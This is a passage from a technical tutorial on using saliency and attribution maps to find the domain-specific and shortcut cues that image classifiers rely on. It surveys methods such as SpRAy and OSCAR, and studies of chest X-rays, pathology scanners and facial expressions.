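With a third domain, such as paintings, the map for "rendered" no longer determines the map for "real". The three sets of weights still tend to add up to roughly zero, but any two of them can vary independently. If the object in a rendered picture is bright for both "real" and "painting", the maps may only show where the white background is absent. If the object is bright only for "real", it probably shares something with photographs in particular.

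Swapping backgrounds tests the object more directly. One can paste a photographed car onto a white background and a rendered car onto a street, and record the "rendered" score minus the "real" score for all four combinations of car and background. In the invented example, this difference depends only on the background. If Zunino and colleagues' reading is right, replacing a photographed car with a rendered one on the same white background should shift the discriminator's output towards "real". Pasting leaves edges that a network might detect, so the unswapped pictures need the same cutting and pasting.

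Matched pairs show the same content in both domains, such as one tissue sample scanned on two machines. Any difference the discriminator detects must come from how the images were made. Such pairs are hard to get for photographs and renderings, but Peng and colleagues rendered their textured 3D models a second time in plain grey, which gives matched pairs for studying surface texture.

A discriminator may also miss real differences. If the white background is enough to identify every rendered picture, training puts little pressure on the network to learn about reflections or surface texture. Replacing the backgrounds and training a new discriminator can reveal another cue, and one can repeat this until accuracy falls to chance.

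### Telling real images from generated ones

Ristori, Bindini and colleagues used discriminators to judge how realistic generated images are (*Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, October 2026). They trained one discriminator per image generator on 45,000 real and 45,000 generated images, and held out another 5,000 of each to choose the best version. The generators came from four datasets, including FFHQ, a collection of faces.

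The discriminators learned the artefacts of one generator instead of a general difference between real and generated images. On FFHQ, they correctly identified 99.5% of the images from their own generator and 99.3% of the real photographs, but only 0.03% of the images from other generators. Ristori and colleagues conclude that a discriminator labels any image "real" by default if it lacks the artefacts the discriminator learned to detect.

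If "real" is only a default, a region that the maps mark as evidence for "real" may just be free of artefacts. The result is also a reason for caution in generalising from Syn2Real, because a discriminator may learn differences specific to the two collections rather than general differences between renderings and photographs.

For their maps, Ristori and colleagues used Integrated Gradients, which changes the picture step by step from a baseline image to the original, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the pixel's total change. They took the median size of these values in each picture and averaged it over all pictures to get a number s. With a as the discriminator's accuracy, their score for a generator is

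a + a¹⁰⁰ (1 − s)

A high score means that the generated images are easy to tell from real ones. The researchers compared the scores with how often people mistook generated images for real ones or the reverse. The correlations ranged from −0.69 on ImageNet to −0.96 on pictures of bedrooms, so people tended to make fewer errors on generators with higher scores.

The maps contribute little to this result unless the discriminator is nearly perfect. The factor a¹⁰⁰ is 0.37 at an accuracy of 99% but only 0.006 at 95%, so s has almost no influence at lower accuracies. Taking the median size also discards the location and sign of the evidence, so the correlations don't test whether the maps mark the right regions.

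Grad-CAM and related methods worked less well in the score. Their coarse maps highlighted similar central regions for every generator, while the pixel-level methods gave more varied maps.

### Masking the features that identify a scanner

Some researchers use a discriminator to find domain cues and then remove them. *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, August 2026) did this with images of prostate cancer tissue. The aim was to predict whether the cancer would return within five years, including on images prepared or scanned differently from those in training.

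The researchers started with a pathology model that represents each patch of tissue as 768 numbers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites such a list as a longer one made mostly of zeros, to turn these into 3,840 features, each meant to respond to one recognisable pattern. They then averaged the features over each tissue sample and trained a linear discriminator to identify which of two scanners had scanned it. They had 8,141 samples scanned on both, so the discriminator learned from matched pairs.

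Because the discriminator is linear and the features are never negative, the sign of a feature's weight shows which scanner it indicates. Witte and colleagues ranked the features that indicated the second scanner, set the top ones to zero, and trained a relapse classifier on images from the first scanner only. The table gives the percentage chance that the classifier ranks a relapse case above one without relapse, where guessing would score 50.

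| Test images | Original 768 numbers | All sparse features | 256 masked | 3,500 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two scanners, average | 68.4 | 69.3 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| Tissue from another part of the prostate | 65.4 | 65.5 | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| Thinner slices | 60.5 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| Thicker slices | 58.2 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 59.6 |
| Longer staining | 61.7 | 61.8 | 62.0 | 62.7 |
| The last four, average | 61.4 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

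Masking 256 features gained about a quarter of a point on the two scanners, less than the typical variation between training runs. Masking 3,500 gained 1.3 points over using all the sparse features on the four unfamiliar kinds of image, but only 0.7 points over the original 768 numbers. Masking 3,500 also did worse than the original numbers on thinner slices. Of the 13 settings the researchers tried, 3,500 scored best on these same four sets, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

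It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from removing scanner cues. Masking 3,500 features leaves only 340, and a smaller classifier may generalise better regardless of which features remain. Witte and colleagues compared masking scanner features with masking random ones, but only on an index of whether similar samples share a diagnosis-related label or a domain. Masking the scanner features raised this index, while random masking hardly changed it until they had masked about 1,000 features. They don't report the same comparison for relapse prediction.

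They also mapped where individual features were active. The scanner features often responded to the same or similar tissue regions in both versions of a sample, and some responded to the background. With matched pairs, a scanner cue can be a difference in how strongly a feature responds to the same tissue, and a map of locations would not make that difference obvious.

When the researchers plotted all the features, those with large weights for the scanner were mostly separate from those with large weights for relapse, so many features that identify the scanner may matter little for predicting relapse. The same limit applies to any discriminator's maps, because they come from a different network than the classifier. The maps would be the same whether an object classifier relied on the white background or ignored it.

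## Finding the cues a task classifier uses, and how they change

A user has to map an object classifier's own outputs to find out whether it relies on white backgrounds. One map can suggest a cue, but people easily see patterns in a handful of pictures, so it helps to decide in advance which images to examine and which results would be evidence against the suspected cue.

### Reading one model

1. Run the classifier on held-out images. Set aside the borderline ones, where the two highest class probabilities are close (within 0.1, say), and sort the rest into correct and wrong.
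2. Pick about 20 images at random from each of the three groups.
3. Map the predicted class and its closest rival for every image. If the prediction is wrong, map the true class too.
4. Write down the suspected cue, the class it supports, and the kind of image that would count against the idea.
5. Only then look at more images.

Correctly classified images show what normally supports a class, but they usually contain both the object and its typical surroundings. In misclassified images, the cue may appear without the object. If the classifier labels an empty street "skateboard", something other than a skateboard must have led to that label. Borderline images can reveal weaker cues. A background that adds 0.5 to a class's logit changes the label if the class would otherwise trail by 0.3, but not if it already leads by 5.

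Writing down the suspected cue before checking a fresh set of maps guards against coincidence. Suppose a classifier ignores 20 background features, and each has an independent 5% chance of seeming to match the first set of maps. The chance that at least one seems to match is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Any one of them named beforehand has only a 5% chance of seeming to match the fresh set.

The "father" map that fell mostly on the child shows why it helps to map more than one output. In the same picture, Zhang and colleagues found the evidence for "couple" on the two adults, so not every map falls on the child. A user could record the hypothesis that the classifier treats a child as evidence for "father", and note that high "father" scores for men photographed alone would count against it. Pictures of a child with a woman would show whether the classifier needs a man at all.

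The "sink" map fell on the tap, but sinks and taps often appear together, so checking this cue requires pictures that show one without the other. If the classifier relies on the tap, a garden tap should get a fairly high "sink" score, and a sink without a tap should get a lower score than usual. These pictures are a first check, but they also differ in other ways, so proof requires changing the tap within a picture.

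### Comparing maps with coded facial movements

For some tasks, experts have described which regions should matter. The Facial Action Coding System divides facial expressions into muscle movements called action units, such as lowering the brows or pulling up the corners of the lips. An expression such as happiness is a combination of these units, so a user can check whether the classifier's evidence for happiness is in the parts of the face that those units move.

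The 2018 journal version of the Excitation Backprop paper applied the method to facial expressions and medical images. According to Bargal and Zunino, its uses there included interpreting models, helping people annotate data and diagnosing misclassifications.

*Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Facial Action Units When Doing Expression Recognition?* (2015) compares a network's internal features with these units. For each filter (a set of weights that produces one feature map) in the third convolutional layer, the researchers found the ten training images with the strongest response, then used guided backpropagation to trace the strongest activation back to the pixels. Several filters responded to regions that matched action units, including the brow lowerer and the lip corner puller. The researchers judged the match by eye, and they started the backward pass at a hidden neuron instead of an expression's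 output score. The result therefore shows that the network can detect these movements, but not how much each one contributes to "happy" or "sad".

*Verifying Deep Learning-based Decisions for Facial Expression Recognition* (2020) uses a measurement instead of judging the maps by eye. The researchers drew a box around the part of the face where each action unit occurs and calculated the share of the map's positive relevance inside it. They used only images for which the network had correctly predicted the unit. Across three datasets and eight units, the average share exceeded one half in only 6 of 23 cases.

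A low share is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show that the network used the wrong evidence. A box that covers a twentieth of the picture and contains 40% of the relevance has eight times as much as it would if relevance were spread evenly. Facial muscle movements also occur together, so a network might detect a lowered brow partly from the mouth.

The differences between datasets are more interesting for domain analysis. For nose wrinkling, the share of relevance inside the box was 36% on the Actor Study dataset, which supplied training images, but 74% on CK+ and 69% on UNBC. The evidence for a correct output can therefore be distributed differently in different datasets. Some of the difference could come from how the datasets frame the face, since a larger box would contain more relevance from the same map.

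### The doctor and nurse classifier

Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to trace a classifier's errors to its training data. They fine-tuned a VGG16 network, pretrained on ImageNet, to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each occupation from a popular image search engine. The network did well on validation images from the same source but was only 82% accurate on a test set where both occupations had the same mix of men and women.

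The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The network had also labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so gender predicted occupation well in training.

To correct this, the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set while keeping the number of images per class the same. After retraining, accuracy on the balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%, and the researchers judged that the new maps highlighted the right regions.

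The maps alone could not have identified gender as the cue, because a highlighted face might mean that the network used gender, age or a surgical mask. The pattern of errors and the proportions in the training data narrow this down. But the network did not rely on gender alone. A rule that called every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have been right for about 85% of the search results but only 50% of the balanced test set, where the network was right for 82%.

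Retraining supports the explanation because it changed the suspected cause and reduced the errors. However, the new pictures also included new faces, clothes and settings. Adding equally varied pictures while keeping the old proportions of men and women would show how much of the eight-point gain came from balancing the two groups.

### Comparing two models on the same images

Maps can also show how a change in training affects the evidence a model uses. Comparing maps from two models requires more care than reading a map from one, because the maps may differ for reasons unrelated to the change.

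1. Draw images at random from the target domain, leaving out any that either model saw in training.
2. Sort them into four groups: both models right, only the first right, only the second right, and both wrong.
3. With both models, map the true class and every class that either model predicted. Use the same map method, a comparable layer and the same scaling.
4. Train another copy of the first model from a different random start and map the same classes. Differences between the two copies show how much maps vary without any change in the training method.
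5. Have someone describe the highlighted regions without knowing which model produced each map.

Selvaraju and colleagues compared maps from AlexNet and the more accurate VGG16, using pictures that both models classified correctly so that the labels wouldn't reveal which model was better. They asked 54 people to judge from the maps which model was more reliable, on a scale from −2 (AlexNet clearly better) to +2 (VGG16 clearly better). The average was +1.27 for Grad-CAM combined with guided backpropagation, so maps can differ noticeably even when the predictions agree. But guided backpropagation alone, which hardly depends on the class, scored +1.00, so much of the preference may have come from the general appearance of the maps.

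### The shift from metal to wings

Zunino and colleagues use the term "evidence shift" for a change in the highlighted regions between two models. They trained an AlexNet to name the objects in Syn2Real's rendered pictures and tested it on the dataset's photographs. Then they repeated the training with a domain adaptation method by Long and colleagues, which also uses target images and trains the network to process both domains similarly.

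Long and colleagues' method reduces a quantity called the joint maximum mean discrepancy. For two layers with activations z₁ and z₂, its basic form is

‖ mean_source[φ₁(z₁) ⊗ φ₂(z₂)] − mean_target[φ₁(z₁) ⊗ φ₂(z₂)] ‖²

The functions φ₁ and φ₂ turn the activations into longer lists of features, and ⊗ multiplies every feature in one list by every feature in the other. These products capture which activations occur together.

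For example, let z₁ be a response to metal and z₂ the output for "motorcycle", and let φ₁ and φ₂ leave them unchanged. Two renderings have the values (1, 1) and (0, 0), while two photographs have (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both z₁ and z₂ average 0.5 in each domain, so comparing their averages separately shows no difference. But the product z₁z₂ averages 0.5 for the renderings and 0 for the photographs, which gives a discrepancy of 0.25. This measure doesn't favour objects over backgrounds, or wings over metal, so it doesn't determine which cues the adapted network will use.

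In one photograph, the first network classified an airplane as a motorcycle, and the map highlighted the airplane's metal surface. The adapted network classified it correctly, and its map highlighted the wings. Zunino and colleagues describe this as a shift towards more discriminative evidence. Their reading is plausible because motorcycles also have metal surfaces but no wings.

The researchers showed three photographs, all chosen because the first network got them wrong and the adapted one got them right. This excludes photographs where adaptation made the prediction worse or moved the evidence without changing the label. The examples show that a better prediction can come with better-looking evidence, but not how often it does.

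An invented set of 1,000 photographs shows how much the selection could matter. The last column gives the percentage of photographs in each group whose evidence moved onto a distinctive part of the object.

| First network | Adapted network | Photographs | Evidence improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 450 | 20% |
| Wrong | Right | 200 | 80% |
| Right | Wrong | 50 | 10% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 300 | 25% |

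Someone who looked only at the second row would find an improvement in 80% of the photographs, but the figure over all four rows is 33%. A fair sample would be random, or would take a fixed number of photographs from each group and weight the results by group size. The second method is useful because a random sample of 100 would contain only about five photographs that adaptation made worse.

The choice of class also affects the map. Zunino and colleagues' description suggests the first map was for "motorcycle" and the second for "airplane", and a single unchanged network might also highlight metal for one and wings for the other. Mapping both classes with both networks gives four maps, and comparing the two for "airplane" shows what adaptation changed. If the first network already highlighted the wings for "airplane", adaptation may have mainly changed how much that evidence counted against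 "motorcycle".

### Hospital marks in X-rays

Marks on X-rays are a natural target for these methods because they are visible and usually lie outside the lungs. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) shows examples of the hospital tokens that earlier studies identified as possible cues, like the metal token in the pneumonia example.

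Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, examined all 144 attention heads of a ViT-B/16 on 200 chest X-rays from a Covid-19 collection. For each head, they mapped how the class token divided its attention among the 196 image patches. In the first X-ray they examined, one head in the eighth layer placed 34.6% of its attention on a single patch of text printed in the corner and almost none on the lungs. An even division would give each patch 0.5%.

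They counted an image as affected if this head gave patches in the top left corner, on average, more than twice as much attention as patches in the centre. By this measure, 62% of the Covid-19 images were affected, as were 79% of 200 images from ChestX-ray14, a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The first X-ray was an extreme case. Across the affected Covid-19 images, the nine corner patches together received about 15% of the head's attention on average. They found similar heads in two other vision transformers.

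The researchers then painted over the corner with texture from its surroundings. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the affected images and stayed about the same in the others. This is good evidence that the head responds to something in the corner, probably the text.

The head's response to text is weaker evidence of a medical shortcut. The network in the main analysis had learned from ImageNet's general photographs, so this response did not come from learning to diagnose disease. The maps also show self-attention, so they can't show the evidence for a diagnosis.

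To test the effect on diagnoses, Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off the head in a version of the network trained on X-rays. Predictions changed for 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the others. Switching off two more heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%, again with no greater effect on the affected images. They conclude that other parts of the network also carry the text signal. However, the diagnoses may equally have depended very little on the text, and this experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

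Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether maps help users find individual mistakes. They trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 on the NIH images. They then tested both on 25,554 X-rays from other NIH patients, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi.

They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest by its enrichment, which is the chest's share of the map's total divided by its share of the picture's area. If the chest covers 60% of the picture and contains 90% of the map's total, the enrichment is 1.5. An even map has an enrichment of 1. If the network mainly used marks outside the chest when it made mistakes, the maps for those mistakes should have lower enrichment.

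For DenseNet-121, the typical enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and false reports of a finding. Fewer than 3% of the maps for reported findings had enrichment below 1. The table gives the percentage chance that a correct report scored higher than a false one, first on enrichment and then on the network's confidence, with 50 expected from guessing.

| Test images | Enrichment | Confidence |
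|---|---|---|
| NIH, the training hospital | 48.4 | 64.6 |
| Stanford | 48.7 | 60.7 |
| Hanoi | 61.8 | 68.5 |

Enrichment was useless for detecting errors at the first two sites and somewhat informative in Hanoi, where confidence still worked better. Combining enrichment with confidence didn't help. Among images with similar confidence, errors were slightly more common at the NIH when the map was concentrated on the chest, but less common in Hanoi. A combined score tuned on NIH images therefore detected errors less well in Hanoi than confidence alone.

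Chapagai and colleagues think much of this reversal came from differences in which diseases the network reported at each site. Within a single disease, enrichment was close to useless at both sites. They got similar results for DenseNet-121 with two other map methods, so the problem was not specific to Grad-CAM.

They also compared the maps with radiologists' markings on 520 findings from Stanford. The highest point of DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM map fell inside the outlined abnormality 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for points that other radiologists had marked. The figure for ViT-B/16 was 38.1%, though Grad-CAM worked poorly on that network.

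None of this rules out hospital cues. A difference in exposure or in the patient's position could change how the chest itself looks, and the map of a model that used this difference would still have high enrichment. Some failures don't involve a misplaced cue. DenseNet-121 detected 42% of the cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but under 1% at Stanford, although it still tended to give Stanford patients with oedema higher scores than those without. The scores had shifted relative to the cut-off for reporting a finding, which the researchers had set on NIH images. Adjusting the cut-off on a local sample could correct much of that error, but an attention map would not have shown that the cut-off needed adjusting.

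## Summarising attention maps over a whole dataset

### Why a few maps mislead

Maps of a few dozen pictures can suggest a cue, but they give only a rough idea of how often a classifier relies on it. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) point out that a map may look sound because the picture doesn't contain the cue. If a cue occurs in 10% of the pictures of a class, a random sample of 20 will miss it 12% of the time. Hand-picked examples are worse, because taking more of them doesn't remove the selection bias.

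Colour scaling can also mislead. Because programs usually scale each map separately, a caption that adds 5 to the score in one picture and 0.5 in another can look equally bright in both. Some researchers also brighten the weaker values. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) does this for some of its maps by taking the square root of the scaled values, which displays a region at 4% of the maximum as if it were at 20%.

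Viewers also tend to look where they expect the evidence to be. About a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007 have a caption in one corner that names the source. Researchers used the dataset as a benchmark for years without noticing the captions, perhaps because they were looking at the horses.

### The share of the map on the object

One simple summary is the object share, the fraction of a map's positive total that falls inside the object's outline. Averaging it over the images in each domain gives two numbers to compare.

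In an invented example, the average share is 70% for 200 pictures from the home domain and 45% for 200 from a new one, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points in both domains. The standard error of each average is 25/√200 = 1.8 points, and the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.8²) = 2.5 points. The 95% interval for the drop is 25 ± 1.96 × 2.5, or about 20 to 30 points. With only ten pictures per domain, the interval would be roughly 3 to 47 points.

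This calculation treats the pictures as independent. If each set of 200 shows only 40 objects, each from five angles, and the angle hardly affects the share, the interval widens to about 14 to 36 points.

A lower share may just mean that the objects are smaller. Suppose they cover 50% of the picture at home and 25% in the new domain. Enrichment, the share divided by the area, then rises from 1.4 to 1.8, although it is hard to compare across sizes because it can't exceed 2 in the first domain or 4 in the second. Lapuschkin and colleagues use a ratio without this ceiling:

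μ = (average positive relevance per pixel outside the object) / (average positive relevance per pixel inside it)

With the example's averages, μ is 0.6/1.4 = 0.43 in the home domain and 0.73/1.8 = 0.41 in the new domain. By this measure, the classifier relies on the background about as much as before, and the 25-point drop comes from object size.

They used μ to compare a convolutional network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that computes statistics of small image patches and feeds them to a linear classifier. The two recognised horses almost equally well, with average precisions of 81.6% and 80.5%, but the Fisher vector classifier relied much more on context. It recognised boats mainly by the water, and in some pictures the boats had negative relevance because they hid the water. The network relied mostly on the objects, except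 for chairs, dining tables and sofas, which often appear together.

The object share doesn't require aligned images, because each image has its own outline. But both domains need the same kind of outline, since a loose box includes background that a tight outline leaves out. The object share can also miss a change of cue within the object, such as a switch from an airplane's wings to its metal surface or from an animal's shape to its texture.

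### Clustering the maps

Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, doesn't need outlines or a suspected cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues designed it to sort a classifier's maps into groups of similar ones, so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of maps. It works on one class at a time:

1. Compute an LRP map for every picture of the class.
2. Shrink each map to 20 by 20 values by adding up the relevance in each cell.
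3. Link each map to its k most similar maps, where k is the logarithm of the number of maps.
4. Use the links to work out how many well-separated groups there are.
5. Assign the maps to groups and look at examples from each.

Step 4 uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian, L = D − W. Entry wᵢⱼ of W is the strength of the link between maps i and j, and the diagonal matrix D contains each map's total link strength. L has one zero eigenvalue for each completely separate group of maps. For example, four maps linked as two separate pairs give eigenvalues of 0, 0, 2 and 2. A weak link of 0.1 between the pairs changes these to 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. The large jump after the second eigenvalue, called an eigengap, still indicates two groups. The researchers used a rescaled version of L so that they could compare classes of different sizes.

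For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse maps. The evidence was the horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other features of riding competitions in another. In the other two groups it was the caption, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. Clustering the pictures themselves grouped them by scene and colour and didn't reveal the caption.

The caption is the best-known example of what SpRAy can find, but the researchers already knew about it from inspecting individual maps, and there is dispute over how much it proves about the classifier's decisions. SpRAy's new discovery was that the convolutional network used strips of padding as evidence for "aeroplane". The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the pictures by repeating the border pixels, which usually produced plain blue strips in airplane pictures. People had missed the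 network's use of these strips when they looked through maps for all 20 classes.

SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so it relies on a cue appearing in roughly the same place in many pictures. This probably explains why one caption produced two groups. A caption placed at random would produce many small groups or none, while two different cues in the same corner could end up in one group. Very rare cues are also hard to find. With 1,000 maps and natural logarithms, k is about 7. Three pictures that share a cue must then each link to at least five pictures without it, so they can't form a separate group.

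For visual inspection, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) projects the eigenvectors from step 4 onto a two-dimensional plot, where each point is one picture. A user can then look for small clumps that the eigengap didn't reveal. But Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy worked poorly when cues were complex or when very few pictures broke the link between cue and label, and those pictures are often the ones a user most needs to find.

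### Testing a suspected cue with OSCAR

SpRAy leaves the user to judge whether a group is a problem. If the user already suspects a particular attribute, such as the patient's sex or the hospital, a statistical test is possible. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) introduced one called OSCAR in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. It compares three models:

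- The audited model is the one under suspicion.
- The attribute model predicts the suspected attribute.
- The reference model learns the same task as the audited model, but from data in which the attribute doesn't predict the label.

When the attribute is the domain, the attribute model is a domain discriminator. OSCAR then tests whether the audited model also uses the regions that separate the domains.

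The method computes an attention map for each model's prediction on every test image and divides all the images into the same blocks. It ranks the blocks within each image by average attribution. A block's median rank over all images becomes its entry in the model's rank profile. If the audited model uses the attribute, its profile should resemble the attribute model's.

Two profiles may also be similar for harmless reasons, for instance because both models look at the centre of the picture. OSCAR therefore removes the part of each profile that the reference profile predicts, and correlates what remains. This is a partial correlation. If T, A and R are the profiles of the audited, attribute and reference models, it equals

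ρ = (r_TA − r_TR r_AR) / √((1 − r_TR²)(1 − r_AR²))

where r_TA is the ordinary correlation between T and A, and so on. Suppose r_TA is 0.4, r_TR is 0.8 and r_AR is 0.5. The numerator is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so the reference model accounts for all the similarity. If r_TR were only 0.2, ρ would be 0.35.

Achara and colleagues used a permutation test to estimate how easily such a correlation could arise by chance. They shuffled the blocks 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled profiles gave a correlation at least as far from zero as the real one. They also resampled the test images 10,000 times, recomputing ρ each time, to measure the uncertainty from the choice of images.

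The p-values from the permutation test are probably too small, because neighbouring blocks usually have similar ranks but shuffling treats them as unrelated. The main experiments used Grad-CAM, which gives only 7 by 7 positions for ResNet-50 at the usual image size, so the hundreds of blocks in the enlarged map are not hundreds of independent measurements.

The researchers tested OSCAR on three datasets in which they deliberately linked the label to gender or sex. For the faces and X-rays, only 50 of the audited model's 10,000 training images were exceptions to this link.

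| Dataset | Label | Attribute | ρ, ResNet-50 | ρ, InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, faces | Blond hair | Gender | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | Sex | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| ADNI, brain scans | Alzheimer's disease | Sex | 0.89 | Not tested |

Achara and colleagues then raised the proportion of training images that broke the link, in steps up to 40%. For ResNet-50, ρ fell below zero on CelebA and towards zero on CheXpert. On CheXpert the ordinary correlation between the audited and attribute models hardly changed, so the reference model was essential. They suggest that a negative ρ indicates a cue in a specific place and a ρ near zero indicates a more diffuse cue. This reading is tentative, because InceptionV3 gave a slightly negative ρ on CheXpert.

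OSCAR also detected that the biased CelebA network used gender to predict hair colour, which a common test of internal features missed. In that test, a simple classifier predicted gender from the network's features with an AUC of 0.982 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), but it scored almost as high on the balanced network, at 0.972. Both networks had encoded gender, so the test couldn't show which one used it for hair colour.

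The blocks' contributions to ρ can be drawn as a map. Each contribution is the product of the block's two remaining values, after standardising them. The product is positive when the audited and attribute models both rank the block higher than the reference model predicts, and also when both rank it lower, so a block can appear bright in either case.

As a practical test, the researchers used these maps to weaken features in the suspected regions and strengthen those in regions shared with the reference model. On CelebA, ResNet-50's accuracy for its worst combination of hair colour and gender rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When the maps' values were moved to other places, accuracy averaged 21.1%, so location mattered. On CheXpert, accuracy rose only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and InceptionV3 got slightly worse. Choosing how strongly to change the features also required labelled images from a balanced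 test set, which a user may not have for a new domain.

OSCAR depends more on alignment than SpRAy does, because it reduces the whole dataset to one profile. The faces were cropped to similar positions, the X-rays were already roughly aligned, and the researchers registered the brain scans to an atlas of 95 regions. A hospital token that moves between corners could disappear from the median ranks. OSCAR also tests only the attribute the user names, so it wouldn't have discovered the blue strips unless someone had labelled them.

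### Shortcuts in more than one place

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) is a follow-up from the same group. It uses the same three models but computes the partial correlation separately within each image. This gives each image a shortcut map, which marks blocks where the audited model agrees with the attribute model more than the reference model predicts. Swapping the roles of the attribute and reference models gives a task map. The method keeps only the positive contributions, joins each image's two maps into one list of numbers, and sorts these lists into groups, usually eight.

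They group the images with k-means, which assigns each image to one group, and with non-negative matrix factorisation. The factorisation describes each image as a mixture of patterns, so one image can show several shortcuts.

To test whether the groups help to find mistakes, they measured each group's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk. With non-negative matrix factorisation, the riskiest 20% of images contained 31.5% to 73.8% of the errors, depending on the dataset and network. But ranking images by a single number, the agreement between the audited and reference models, did better in nine of ten cases. The groups are therefore more useful for showing what kinds of shortcut exist than for finding errors. An even simpler check, which requires no maps, would be to flag the images that the two models label differently.

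The researchers also changed the images and the networks to test whether the marked regions mattered. In Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, they covered an eighth of each picture. Covering the main task regions lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.5 points, compared with 8.7 points for random regions. Covering the main shortcut regions raised accuracy by 1.3 points. The difference between task and shortcut regions was less clear on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, where covering the shortcut regions lowered accuracy by 4.1 points.

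Inside the network, they multiplied the features at each location i by

γᵢ = (1 − sᵢ)(1 + tᵢ)

Here sᵢ and tᵢ are the shortcut and task values, scaled from 0 to 1 after removing the overlap between the two maps. A location with s = 1 is switched off, and one with s = 0 and t = 1 counts double. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst combinations of label and attribute, and how much each change reduced it. A negative reduction means the gap grew.

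| Dataset | Attribute | ViT: gap | ViT: suppress shortcut | ViT: both changes | ResNet: gap | ResNet: suppress shortcut | ResNet: both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Gender | 23.7 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 27.6 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| CheXpert | Sex | 36.9 | 13.8 | 12.8 | 41.4 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 41.6 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Camelyon17 | Medical centre | 31.6 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 39.8 | −0.7 | 3.5 |
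| ISIC2019, skin lesions | Source collection | 38.2 | −1.2 | 7.4 | 25.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

These figures use each group's average map. A single map for the whole dataset usually worked less well. On CheXpert, for example, it reduced the vision transformer's gap by 5.4 points instead of 12.8. Even the best results left most of the gap, though repeating the procedure five times increased the reduction on CheXpert to 20.3 points.

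Comparing three models on the same image doesn't require aligning different images, so a shortcut can be in a different place in each one. But the grouping step still compares block by block. Eight groups can represent a token that appears in a few typical positions, but not one that appears anywhere. Achara and colleagues acknowledge that poor alignment could affect the groups for Waterbirds, Camelyon17 and ISIC2019, but they haven't measured how much.

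### Cues without a location

Suppressing the shortcut regions did little for Camelyon17 and ISIC2019, the two datasets whose attribute is the source of the images. The researchers think the cues there include staining, colour calibration, texture and resolution, which can affect the whole image. Images in the two ISIC2019 collections also differ in size (600 by 450 and 1,024 by 1,024 pixels), so resizing may have left traces like those that let networks identify which dataset an image came from.

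An invented example shows why such cues are hard to see. Suppose a classifier uses the overall tint of a picture, which adds 1 to the attribution of each of 100 blocks. The object covers ten of those blocks and adds another 5 to each. The tint supplies 100 of the total attribution of 150, but the classifier appears to rely on the object, because the object's blocks have a value of 6 on the map and all the others have 1.

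In this case the object share is 40%, which a classifier that uses things in the background could also produce. Ranks can't reveal the tint, because adding the same amount to every block leaves their order unchanged. OSCAR and the shortcut groups can therefore detect a diffuse cue only if it is stronger in some blocks than in others, as with the shadow of breast tissue in X-rays.

Clustering can sometimes separate pictures with such a cue from those without it. Delzer and Bender show this with handwritten digits, where half the zeros were red and the rest white. SpRAy sorted the maps into two groups, one where the network used colour and one where it used shape. A user would still need to look at the pictures in each group to see that colour was the difference. Blur or image compression would be much harder to spot, and a tint shared by every picture of a class wouldn't create separate groups.

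Delzer and Bender recommend clustering the relevance in a deeper layer, where cues that overlap in the picture may activate different feature maps. Another option is to add up the relevance over all positions in each feature map. This discards location, so the images don't need to be aligned. If a feature map that responds to pink staining received 30% of the relevance in one hospital's images and 5% in another's, staining would be a clear candidate for a domain cue. This works only if the network represents staining separately. If the same feature map also responds to cell shape, we can't tell from its total which of the two the classifier used.

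## Testing whether a map depends on the whole model

Some methods produce maps that look much the same for a different class, or for a network that has learned nothing. Clustering thousands of such maps is of little use. To detect these methods, researchers change something that should affect the map, such as the network's weights or the chosen output, and check whether the map changes.

### The randomisation test

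Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the best-known check of this kind:

1. Compute the map for a class with the trained network.
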